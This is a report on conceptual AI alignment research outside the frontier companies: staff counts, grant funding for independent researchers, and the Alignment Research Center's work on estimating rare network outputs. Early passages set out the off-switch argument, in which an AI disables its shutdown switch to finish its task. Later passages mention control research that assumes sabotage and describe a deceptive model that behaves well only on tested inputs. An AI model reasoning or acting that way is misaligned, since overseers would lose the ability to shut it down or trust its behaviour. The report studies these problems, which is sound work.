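# Conceptual alignment research outside the frontier AI companies: independent researchers, small nonprofits and university groups

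## What is conceptual alignment research, and how many people do it outside the companies?

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Conceptual alignment research approaches it mainly through definitions, arguments and proofs, while empirical alignment research relies mainly on experiments on AI models. Many alignment researchers work for frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Others live on personal grants or work at small nonprofits or in a few university groups.

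Alignment in this sense concerns a system's motives, not its knowledge or morals. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, notes that an aligned system may be too weak to do what its user asks, or may help a scammer run a phishing campaign because that is what the scammer wants. "AI safety" is a wider term. Arb Research's annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), uses the term to mean technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects. This includes "control", which tries to get useful work out of a system while assuming that the system may be trying to sabotage that work. All the headcounts below are for AI safety staff, so anyone who wants the number of alignment theorists has to separate them out.

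### Arguments, experiments and mixtures

The off-switch problem is a short example of a conceptual argument. Suppose an AI system assigns value 1 to finishing its task and 0 to every other outcome, and its operators will switch it off before it finishes with probability *p*. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 1 − *p*. If it first disables the switch, and doing so lowers the value by a small amount *c*, its expected value is 1 − *c*. Disabling the switch is therefore better by the system's own values whenever *c* is smaller than *p*, even though nobody gave it a goal of staying on.

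This argument doesn't rely on experiments. Its conclusion holds for all systems that fit the description, and only those, so the remaining dispute is about whether real systems will fit it and whether some other pattern of preferences would remove the incentive. Arb Research lists work on the second question, including a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley and another by the researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell.

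Empirical work can instead start with a model that misbehaves. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes research on "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology, where it refers to fruit flies and other species that are convenient to study. Researchers build a toy environment and test whether they can get a real model to show misalignment in it, and how hard that is. Then they try out remedies in a setting where they can measure success and failure.

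Research on debate includes both conceptual and experimental work. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that true claims are, in the limit, easier to defend than false ones. Some of the work is pure theory, such as prover-estimator debate, a set of rules designed by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving. Other work is experimental, such as a study by Salman Rahman and colleagues of whether AI debate helps judges assess controversial claims. A proof can show that honest play wins under stated assumptions, but experiments are needed to test whether actual judges meet those assumptions.

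Theorists sometimes use computers too. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced his return as head of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of neural networks, and explained its method with a simulated pool table. A physicist might expect the balls to spread evenly, run the simulation, find more of them on one side, and then study the dynamics until the calculation agrees with the simulation. Nobody can do such a calculation for a large language model. To learn how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves a given type of maths problem, one has to run it and count. ARC is looking for ways to calculate such numbers from the network's internal workings. The work is conceptual in the sense used here because experiments come second, as a check on the theory.

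Researchers disagree about why anyone should do theory now. Christiano sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In that case, he expects attempts to buy time would yield months or years, much of which people would spend on emergencies, so he wants some of the thinking done in advance. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, does not think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people either, according to Transformer. But he hopes to build a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and trustworthy enough to be left to do it. The two differ on whether AI systems will be any good at this kind of work by the time it is needed. Christiano worries that AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term.

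### Who works outside the companies

Independent researchers set their own research agenda, a connected set of problems they have committed to, and live on grants, donations or savings. Small nonprofits such as ARC, Dovetail Research and CORAL (the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory) pay salaries to a few people who share an agenda. University groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the group around the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, consist of a professor with students and postdoctoral researchers, and the university expects them to publish, teach or both.

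Government institutes are a fourth setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly tests models for dangerous capabilities, but it also has an alignment team with a theoretical agenda. AISI is state-funded and much larger than the nonprofits, so it is a poor guide to how they fare. The headcounts include AISI, so the other three settings have fewer people than the totals.

### Counting by organisation

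The newest headcount, from March 2026, covers only the companies. Olson's newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) reported figures from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The count included temporary fellows and people with vague job titles, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called it too low. None of the three gave another number. The figures do not separate theorists from other safety staff.

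For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) searched for every technical AI safety organisation using Google and Gemini Deep Research, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each in full-time equivalents (FTE). His table lists 70 organisations, 67 of them still active in September 2025, with 604 FTE between them, about double his 2022 estimate of 300. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta account for 90 of the 604, which leaves 514 outside those four companies.

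McAleese gave each organisation a single category. Two of his categories, "theoretical AI safety research" and "agent foundations", are plainly theory. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. The active organisations in the two categories are ARC (4 FTE), Dovetail (5), CORAL (2) and Orthogonal (1). Together they have 12 FTE, or 2 per cent of the total. Adding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which McAleese lists with 10 FTE in agent foundations, would raise the number to 22, but he dates the end of that work to 2024. MIRI now has 5 FTE under advocacy in his separate table of non-technical groups. ARC's figure may now be too low, since Christiano expects the organisation to grow rapidly.

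Twelve is a strict reading. Several groups under other labels also do conceptual work:

- ACS, which studies how many interacting agents behave, has 5 FTE.
- PIBBSS, which brings people from other disciplines into the field, has 5.
- Conitzer's group, under "multi-agent alignment", has 8.
- Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that resembles the brain, counts as 1.

Adding them gives 31 FTE, about 5 per cent of the total. This is a generous count because it treats all their staff as theorists. Including Softmax and the Meaning Alignment Institute, with 3 FTE each, raises the sum only to 37. Arb Research lists people from both groups among those rethinking what AI systems should be aligned to.

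These percentages also depend on a total that is probably too small. McAleese counts 85 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including only 40 at Anthropic, where Glass.ai found 119. Part of the gap comes from Glass.ai's broader definition, which includes staff who protect users from psychological harm. But if Glass.ai's 373 replaced McAleese's 85, the field would total nearly 900 people, and the 12 and the 31 would make up 1.3 and 3.5 per cent of it.

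The table has errors for universities too. A CHAI researcher commented under the post that his centre has about 18 technical FTE, where the table says 10. He added that many academics do safety research without calling it that, and that Chinese groups were missing. McAleese agreed that his figure is the number of people at AI safety organisations, which he uses as a proxy for the size of the field. If he had undercounted every theory group by the same proportion as CHAI, the 31 would become 56. An undercount that large is unlikely for a nonprofit with two or four people, because its staff page is hard to misread, but more plausible for Conitzer's group.

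The total of 604 is also somewhat too high, because it includes 48 FTE at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which largely train researchers or give them somewhere to work. And because each organisation gets only one label, the table misses any theorist whose employer is known for something else. AISI, for example, has the most FTE in the table, and all 50 are listed under "evals", the testing of models.

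### Counting by research agenda

Arb Research instead sorted a year's papers and forum posts into about 70 or 80 research agendas and gave most of them a rough FTE range. Eight of the agendas in its theory chapter have an estimate.

| Agenda | What its researchers are trying to do | FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents | Find conditions under which a system that modifies itself keeps its goals | 1–10 |
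| High-actuation spaces | Describe a system's goals in terms that do not depend on what it runs on | 1–10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety process works in the limit, given enough data, training and model capacity | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations | Predict a neural network's outputs from its mechanism at least as well as by sampling them | 1–10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Prove when powerful systems will have properties such as power-seeking | 1–10 |
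| Other corrigibility work | Work out what stops AI systems from reliably accepting correction | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | Explain which concepts a system learns and how to translate them into another system's | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents that defines when two of them are aligned | 3 |
| Naive sum | | 14–73 |

The sum is naive because, as Arb Research warns, people appear under more than one heading. Wentworth and Lorell, for example, are listed under both behaviour alignment theory and natural abstractions, and if each range includes their full time, the sum counts them twice. One of the eight agendas, asymptotic guarantees, also falls outside the three settings, because AISI funds the work and its own staff make up most of the names listed. Without that agenda, the range is 9 to 63.

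Counting other work would raise the number. The review lists eight names under agent foundations but gives no estimate. Its separate chapter on systems of many AIs includes a theory agenda with 10 FTE, and names Conitzer and people from ACS. Debate, the mixed case, is in another chapter and has no estimate, so the sum leaves out its theorists.

The ranges are uncertain. Arb Research describes in detail how its team gathered and filtered more than 3,000 links, but doesn't explain how it arrived at the FTE figures, and six of the eight theory agendas have the same range of 1 to 10. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and say that they are not specialists in most of the subjects. They asked 50 safety researchers to look over the draft, but some mistakes remained. A commenter from AE Studio pointed out that three of the company's works were listed under titles that did not exist,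 although the links led to real works.

A simpler check is to count the names. Arb Research lists 41 different people under its nine theory headings, or 33 without the eight listed under asymptotic guarantees. The count doesn't measure how many hours they work, and the lists are only samples ("some names", in the review's words). But the team ran every post on the Alignment Forum, where much of this work first appears, through software filters and checked the remaining posts by hand, so it would probably have listed more people if there were hundreds of active theorists.

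Theory is a small part of the field by any of these estimates. Arb Research guesses that more than 500 FTE, nearly all in industry, go to "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training on its outputs. Christiano, writing while he was recruiting for ARC's programme, put the large majority of current alignment research in three areas: shaping how models generalise from training, preventing malicious behaviour, and detecting misalignment. He counted ARC's programme as an exception. One reader objected that most real alignment effort goes into ordinary reinforcement learning, which his list leaves out. If so, theory's share is even smaller.

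### People without an organisation

Both counts are weakest on independent researchers. McAleese started from a list of organisations and gave only a few individuals, including Byrnes, their own rows. His table does not include Wentworth and Lorell, who appear twice in Arb Research's review.

Arb Research does better here because it searched for papers and posts, so it could find anyone who published within the year, but not people who shared drafts privately or had nothing ready to show. Its reviewers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems one can already write a paper about, and early conceptual work often hasn't reached that stage.

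The evidence fits a few dozen full-time people better than a dozen or several hundred. The generous reading of McAleese's table gives 31, and the count of names outside AISI gives 33, though the near match is partly luck because only the first figure accounts for working time. The true total would pass 100 only if there were more than twice as many theorists outside the organisations included in the 31 as inside them. That remains possible, since neither count involved a search for such people one by one.

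## How do independent researchers support themselves?

Independent researchers are self-employed and usually live on a series of grants, each of which pays for some months of work. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth, himself an independent researcher, called it an awesome job and told others how to get it. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Richard Möhn explained why he was stopping after four years, during which he had nine months of funding.

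Both men applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which Wentworth thought was the best source of money for this kind of work. The fund belonged to EA Funds, which collects donations and passes them on as grants, and is part of a charity called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). EA Funds reports that LTFF made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $42,000 on average. The fund closed in August 2026, so both accounts are out of date, though much of what they describe still holds.

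### Getting the first grant

Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things over the next year and got his first grant in late 2019. In 2021, at 29, he expected to make about $90,000. Each grant application took him about a day, and he got a decision in about a month. At the time, LTFF's managers complained that they had too few good projects to fund.

Wentworth's application took only a day because he had done most of the work beforehand. He advises newcomers to first read what others have tried, then pick a problem, publish their reasoning for the choice on LessWrong, and revise it when readers find holes. He guessed that someone with his background would need a few months for this. Nobody pays for those months, so newcomers need money already in hand to live on.

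Oliver Habryka, then one of LTFF's managers, had given Wentworth a rough model of who got money. Some applicants showed in the application itself that they understood the alignment problem and had a real plan. Others had a reference from someone the managers trusted, or public writing that showed the same understanding. Few people could show it through the application alone, so Wentworth advised newcomers to write in public. He also told them to prepare answers to two questions from the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? Wentworth, a successful applicant who knew some of the managers, guessed that a large majority of people with clear answers got funded, but he warned readers that this was speculative.

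The fund's own figures are less encouraging. In LTFF's report for January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 327 grants worth $12.16 million. The managers rejected about a quarter of applications after a quick first look and accepted half of the rest, or 37.4 per cent overall. The median wait was 29 days, close to Wentworth's figure of a month.

Some applicants wait much longer than the median. Later in 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was unsure of its own income and put on hold roughly the weakest 40 per cent of the grants it would otherwise have made. One person commented on the fund's report that they had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over the following four months and heard nothing. A manager apologised for missing the emails. A wait like that is hard for someone living on savings, who needs to know whether to look for a job.

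### Getting paid

Sometimes a fund chooses the researcher but someone else provides the money. In December 2021 LTFF's managers recommended that a private donor pay $50,000 for Wentworth's research, according to EA Funds' *December 2021* grant report. That would last about seven months at the income he had reported.

Some of the money sits in donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend gifts to charities, so it can't go directly to an individual researcher. Setting up a charity takes too much time and money for one person's project, but the researcher can sign an agreement with a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that takes the grant on their behalf. According to Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, the sponsor holds the money, provides contracts, makes it possible to pay salaries and expenses, files the returns and checks that the spending serves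 a charitable purpose.

Ashgro, a sponsor for AI safety projects, typically charges 5 to 10 per cent of a project's revenue, or $3,000 to $6,000 on $60,000 a year. In return, it handles accounting, grant and expense management, and personnel matters.

Without a sponsor, the researcher does all of that. Möhn settled on $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year, which he said sounds like a lot to a student but not much compared with what software developers earn. From that he had to pay his own social insurance and save for periods without funding, and he spent working time on accounts and taxes. In the United States, where health insurance usually comes with a job, a self-employed researcher has to buy that too, so Wentworth's $90,000 was worth less than a $90,000 salary.

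Independent researchers also need somewhere to work. Möhn worked in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, far from the cities where most alignment researchers live, and didn't want to move for family reasons. In those cities, independent researchers can rent a desk among people in the same field. Mox, a shared workplace for the AI safety community in San Francisco, reported 183 members and 15 private offices, and gets most of its income from memberships, offices and outside fellowships. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers a grant, office space and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. According to its call for proposals, Foresight favours AI-first projects whose members want to take part in person, which suits people building tools better than theorists. Such places also give researchers colleagues, whom those working alone tend to lack.

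When a grant ends, the next funder wants to know what the money produced. For someone like Wentworth, who published most of his work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, most of that information is already public. But 52 of the grantees in the 2022–23 report, about one in six, asked LTFF not to publish an entry on their grants. That puts them at a disadvantage if they apply elsewhere, because funders who don't know them have less information to judge them by.

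### Renewal or exit

Möhn began in April 2016 as a research student at Kagoshima University, two years after finishing a bachelor's degree in computer science. He spent much of that year trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organisation. From April 2017 he supported himself with part-time work and used his remaining hours to write software he hoped would get him hired. In 2018 he applied to Ought, an AI research organisation, which didn't take him on.

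Möhn's funding came from Paul Christiano, who now leads ARC, and covered nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn spent part of that time reading about the field and listing 23 possible projects, then chose one and ran experiments for it. He judged that the results weren't good enough to persuade Christiano to continue the funding. He then applied to LTFF and the EA Foundation Fund, which both turned him down. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams work on research projects, had accepted him and picked his proposal for one of its teams. But he had no money to live on during the three-month camp, so he looked for a software job.

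Möhn's two rejections were not unusual. At LTFF's later acceptance rate of 37.4 per cent, he would have had a 39 per cent chance of being rejected both times, if the decisions had been independent. Möhn blamed himself more than the funds. He thought he should have spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning, instead of trying to produce results and get hired from the start. He also blamed his habit of switching areas, which meant starting from scratch each time.

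When a commenter on his post asked whether more funding would have helped, Möhn replied that it would have broken the circle he was stuck in. Funders want results and people who will vouch for the applicant, but getting either takes time, and applicants need funding to have that time.

Project grants suit people who already have the skills and can leave other work for a year to do a project, then go back. In conceptual alignment, a person may need a year or more of study before their project is worth funding, and by the end of the project they may have lost their place in their old career. The skills are also of little use elsewhere, so it makes sense to stay in the field, but a project grant doesn't provide for that. People with families or established careers have the most to lose, and many never apply.

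Short grants favour applicants who arrive well prepared, usually because someone else has paid for their preparation. Wentworth had never been to graduate school, but he said that his undergraduate courses looked a lot like a PhD programme, and he thought a few months of preparation would be enough for someone like him. Möhn estimated that he had needed two years of study. Funders still have a reason to like short grants, because they can try more people on a fixed budget and stop paying sooner when the work goes badly.

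Researchers on shorter grants also have to renew their funding more often. Six months is a realistic term. *The grant decision boundary*, the Long-Term Future Fund's lightly fictionalised list of grants that its managers only just accepted or rejected, includes a six-month stipend to continue independent safety research. Suppose that each renewal succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others. This figure is an assumption, since funders don't publish renewal rates for alignment theorists. A researcher on six-month grants needs five renewals to cover three years, and the chance of winning all five is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. With twelve-month grants, the researcher needs two renewals and has a 64 per cent chance of avoiding a gap.

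A researcher on six-month grants would need about a 91 per cent chance of winning each renewal to match the 64 per cent chance of avoiding a gap on longer grants. The estimate that 33 per cent of researchers on six-month grants avoid a gap is probably too low, because it assumes that everyone has the same chance of renewal. If some win nearly every renewal and others hardly any, with the average still at 80 per cent, more of them avoid a gap. In the extreme case, where four in five always succeed and the rest always fail, 80 per cent avoid a gap on either length of grant.

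A researcher who loses one renewal and wins the next can continue if they have enough savings for the months in between. At Möhn's $5,000 a month, three months cost $15,000, a quarter of his yearly income before social insurance. Möhn did not go back to research, but he coordinated applications for a later AI Safety Camp. On his LessWrong profile he mentions the projects "we're sponsoring" at Ashgro, so he seems to have gone on to do paperwork for other people's research.

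### Who gives grants to individuals in 2026

LTFF closed partly because grants to individuals are hard to make. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing head, Caleb Parikh, wrote that many of the grants he had been most excited about were legally complex, such as grants to individuals. These complex grants took up a disproportionate amount of CEA's time and put it at disproportionate risk, and he found himself limiting what he would consider. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but didn't want to work under it. His other reasons were that several other funders now make many grants in technical AI safety, which few did in 2017, and that he and his colleagues had other work that seemed more useful to them.

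The managers have divided the remaining money, about $3.7 million, between old applicants and new funds. Some of the applicants' share goes through Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders choose projects together.

| Source of money | Amount in 2026 | Size of a grant | How to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF (closing) | About $2.8 million left for existing applications and similar projects | About $42,000 on average over its lifetime | Existing applicants only |
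| Transformative AI Fund | About $1 million to start with | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | Always open |
| Lightcone Commons | $15–25 million expected in the first round | No standard size | Always open, with a round every three months |
| grantmaking.ai | $1 million in one round | $5,000 to $50,000 | Priority deadline of 13 July |

These sums are for many kinds of AI safety work, including policy, and for organisations as well as individuals, so theorists will get only part of them. The last row comes from *Open Thread 441* on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten. The Commons has also taken in recent applications from LTFF, grantmaking.ai and Manifund, a website where people choose projects to fund from a budget given to them by a donor. Someone who applied to any of the three may not need to write a new application.

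The Transformative AI Fund is LTFF's successor at EA Funds. It accepts individual applicants, and EA Funds and CEA are working on ways to make grants to individuals easier to handle. Its first $1 million would pay 11 people for a year at Wentworth's 2021 income, so it needs donors. The charity evaluator Giving What We Can recommended LTFF, but it has not yet evaluated the new fund and doesn't recommend it for now, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds* page.

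The fund's purpose may matter more to independent researchers than its size. EA Funds argues that AI safety is short of organisations, and that small early grants make it less risky to found one. It describes its grants as funding for "early-stage" work, for individuals as much as for organisations. Such grants suit a researcher in the first year of an agenda very well, but they are a poor fit by the fourth year, when renewals are in question.

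Lightcone Commons has far more money and chooses projects differently. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes how evaluators rank the projects they know, while funders either rank projects themselves or decide which evaluators to follow. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would pay up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. On the platform, no funder or evaluator can block a grant that another wants to make.

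For a theorist this has an advantage over a single committee, because theorists disagree a great deal about which agendas are worth anything and an applicant needs to convince only one funder. The drawback is that although a screening team reads every application, evaluators don't have to, so an unknown applicant still needs an evaluator to take an interest. A reader pointed out in a comment on EA Funds' announcement that in such a small field, many recipients will be friends and former colleagues of the funders. Habryka now runs the platform, and a reference from a trusted person, which he described to Wentworth in 2021, may matter as much as it did then. Möhn thought he had lacked such relationships.

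Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* page still has only a short form, which covers the applicant's work, how they would use the money, who is involved and some practical details. The Commons also arranges fiscal sponsorship for individuals whose work counts as charitable. The funder pays its fees of up to 5 per cent on top of the grant, which is better for researchers who would otherwise pay a sponsor out of the grant. The Commons accepts applicants from any country, but Habryka has found it nearly impossible to send money to Russia or India.

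Waiting times have grown, at least for the ordinary route. Applications for Lightcone Commons' first round closed on 22 August 2026, with decisions planned for about 22 October and payment within a month of that. Anyone who applied on 23 August would hear in January. The organisers say on their home page, *The commons without the tragedy*, that they have decided the first round, and they list what it funded.

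Payment comes about three months after the application deadline, so someone on a six-month grant from the Commons has to apply for the next one halfway through, when they may have little to show. If they miss that deadline, they face three months without income. Habryka's remedy is direct grants, which people with a budget from a funder can make on their own. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the next round also funds it, the first $10,000 from that round refills the giver's budget. He wants most successful applicants in later rounds to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks.

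EA Funds also hopes to be fast but has declined to give a turnaround time until it can meet it. It has promised to publish performance figures in its first quarterly report, before the end of 2026. The nearest recent comparison for acceptance rates comes from outside AI safety. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) reports that the general ACX Grants programme, which takes ideas from many fields, funded 42 of 654 applications, or 6 per cent. That rate is a poor guide to an alignment fund, where applicants share a subject and often know what the managers want, but it shows how low acceptance rates can fall when a programme is open to everyone.

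### A patron instead of a fund

Some researchers have the support of a single institution, so they can keep their own agenda without applying for grants every few months. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, is a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit founded by Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency. Byrnes lived on grants before he joined. In a comment that Wentworth quoted in his guide, Byrnes reassured readers who, like him, would never announce that they were aiming for a major contribution.

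That temperament suits having a patron better than applying for grants. Grant applicants have to keep persuading strangers that their next six months of work will matter, whereas Byrnes mainly has to keep the confidence of one institute. He can spend a year learning neuroscience without having to present it as a project. An institute can also handle payroll, insurance and tax, which Möhn had to do alone.

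Relying on a patron is safer than relying on twelve-month grants only if the patron is more likely to renew. If a patron reconsiders once a year and continues with probability 0.8, the researcher has a 64 per cent chance of three unbroken years, the same as someone on twelve-month grants. Whether the patron continues depends on the interests of one donor or a few people. A fellow who loses a patron after several years may have no applications in progress and little practice in writing them, whereas a grantee whose fund closes can at least apply to another, as LTFF's applicants are now doing.

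Patronage is also hard to get by applying. LTFF took applications from anyone, as do the two new funds, but a fellowship like Byrnes's usually depends on an institute already liking the person's work. Patronage can support an established theorist, but it does little for a newcomer whose first two years of study nobody wants to fund.

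## How do small nonprofits organise theoretical research?

A small nonprofit gives a theorist a salary and colleagues who work on the same problem. In return, the theorist usually works on an agenda that someone else chose. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the best-documented example, because its staff publish their plans, admit which parts don't work yet, and supported a former colleague who wrote a long critique.

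### How ARC works

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. According to its home page, its researchers reject an algorithm as soon as they can tell a plausible story in which it eventually breaks down, so they can rule out most ideas on paper without building anything. This suits a group of a few people, but ARC admits that its researchers may miss a method that works only because real models have some helpful structure.

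McAleese's 2025 table listed ARC with four full-time-equivalent staff. *Heuristic explanations*, the entry on ARC's agenda in Arb Research's online review, lists four people. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) lists ARC addresses for all six authors. Two people appear on both lists, making eight in total. Not all of them have worked at ARC full time. Mike Winer, one of the six authors, was a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in late 2025.

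That year Winer invited someone with a background in statistical physics to visit ARC for two weeks, and *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes the visit. ARC works from Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley that houses 15 to 20 AI safety organisations and provides meals. The visitor thought ARC resembled a university computer science lab. Researchers have projects, meet regularly to get past obstacles, publish papers and give talks, and they spend much of the day arguing about combinatorics problems at a whiteboard.

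New researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) usually come for ten weeks first and take a full-time job afterwards if both sides want it. ARC looks for people who have studied computer science, mathematics or theoretical physics. It can watch candidates work on its own problems during those weeks, whereas a grant fund often has to judge applicants by their public writing and references, as Wentworth learned. But this route is open only when ARC is hiring, and it paused hiring in January 2024.

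### From hidden knowledge to explanations

The first big problem ARC worked on was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report information that it uses internally but doesn't reveal in its outputs. For example, a model might predict what a bank's security cameras will show. If a burglar tampers with a camera, the model may correctly predict that the footage will look normal, even though its internal calculations reflect the burglary. People who see only the prediction will think the money is safe, so ARC wanted a way to make the model report the burglary.

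In October 2024, Jacob Hilton, now vice-president of research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described what came next in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. The original ELK report covered many possible solutions, most of which ARC later dropped. From 2022 its researchers concentrated on what they call heuristic explanations, which are rough arguments that predict a result without proving it. Mathematicians often make such arguments. For example, they expect there to be infinitely many twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13) because there would be if primes were scattered roughly at random with their known density, but nobody has proved it. ARC wanted a formal language for such arguments so that a computer could find one for a neural network.

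An explanation like that could help with the bank. Suppose ARC could explain why the model predicts normal footage on days when nobody touches the cameras. On a new day, a program could check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If it didn't, something else would be producing the prediction, and the program could raise an alarm. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Its researchers also hoped to use explanations to estimate the probability of very rare outputs, such as a catastrophic action that testers would probably never see.

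The team tried the rare-output idea on small language models in 2024. A method that drew on heuristic explanations beat plain sampling, which runs the model on many random inputs and counts how often the rare output appears. It did not beat red-teaming, where testers search for inputs that cause the rare output. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes how the team then moved to simpler networks with random weights.

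In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also chose sampling as the benchmark for its estimates. Eric Neyman writes in ARC's *Competing with sampling* that the group used to look for good estimates without any benchmark for what was good enough.

### Predicting an average without running the network

A simple example is a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The network computes *z* = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂, then outputs *z* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The problem is to find its average output.

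Sampling estimates the average output by running random inputs and averaging the results. The output has a standard deviation of about 2.9, so the typical error after 100 runs is about 0.29. Reducing it to about 0.029 takes 10,000 runs.

The other way is to calculate the average from the weights. A weighted sum of independent bell curves is another bell curve, and its variance here is 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. If the negative values of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ are replaced by 0, its average becomes σ/√(2π). This gives 5/2.507, or about 1.995, without running the network.

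In a larger network, the next layer takes in many such outputs, which no longer follow a bell curve and are correlated because they depend on the same inputs. The calculation then has to track their means, variances and correlations, along with a series of corrections for the changed shape. These quantities are all called cumulants. ARC's algorithm, cumulant propagation, estimates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before until it reaches the output. Tracking more cumulants takes more computing time but gives a better answer.

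ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that some method of this kind can do at least as well as sampling on any network, with the same amount of computing. The estimator gets the network's weights and an explanation of their structure, which can be about as long as the weights. It may take as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error must be at most ε² times the variance of the output. In the small example, ε = 0.1 allows the time of 100 runs and an error of 0.29, the same as sampling.

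Neyman points out that the explanation in this version could simply state the answer. ARC therefore requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network and judges it by its average error. An explanation of limited length can't contain the answers to every question that might be chosen.

ARC wants to use such an estimator to measure risks too rare to find by sampling. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, each has a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it, but about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately. If instead a single process inside the model brought about all three conditions together, the true probability would be one in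 a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

An estimator must not infer independence, or anything else, from a sample of good behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the methods it accepts "mechanistic" but has no formal definition of the word. Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a working rule, which is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen looks like behaviour you have. He applies it to every part of the network as well as to the whole. The rule is this strict because a deceptive model would behave well on exactly the inputs that testers try.

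### What ARC achieved in 2025 and 2026

Neyman reported at the end of 2025 that ARC had matched sampling on several problems with no learned structure, including estimating the chance that a random direction points to the positive side of all of a set of random planes. The same approach worked for estimating the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula. ARC also believed it had an algorithm for random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic type of neural network in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next.

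Wu and colleagues published the MLP result, with proofs, in May 2026. In a network with *n* units in each layer, one run takes about *n*² operations, so sampling needs time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². Their best algorithm needs time proportional to *n*/ε². The proof covers networks of a fixed depth, with random weights and a restricted type of unit, and holds only when the required error is small. In experiments on networks with a more common type of unit and four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew as the estimated events became rarer.

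The method is less accurate in deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers and *K* is the highest order of cumulant they track. If the error grows at that rate, going from four layers to eight multiplies it by 8 when *K* is 3. ARC has set this problem in a public contest. According to its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the first networks have eight hidden layers of 256 units, and later rounds offer at least $100,000 in prizes.

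Learned structure is a much bigger obstacle than depth. *AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a set of tiny models trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and they failed on one with 432. Yet ARC can predict the average output of the random, untrained networks in the 2026 paper, which had 327,680 weights.

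ARC's full plan requires trained networks. ARC would watch a model's training, record the structure that training adds, use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower the estimate. Winer lists what this requires and is frank about ARC's progress.

| What the plan needs | State of the work in 2026, in Winer's account |
|---|---|
| Estimators that match sampling | Work on some random networks, including wide MLPs; each new type of network still teaches ARC something |
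| A way to detect structure during training and pass it to the estimator | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real-world inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot | Very little work so far, but ARC now has a list of bounded technical questions |
| A mathematical definition of the behaviour to train towards | The most neglected part |
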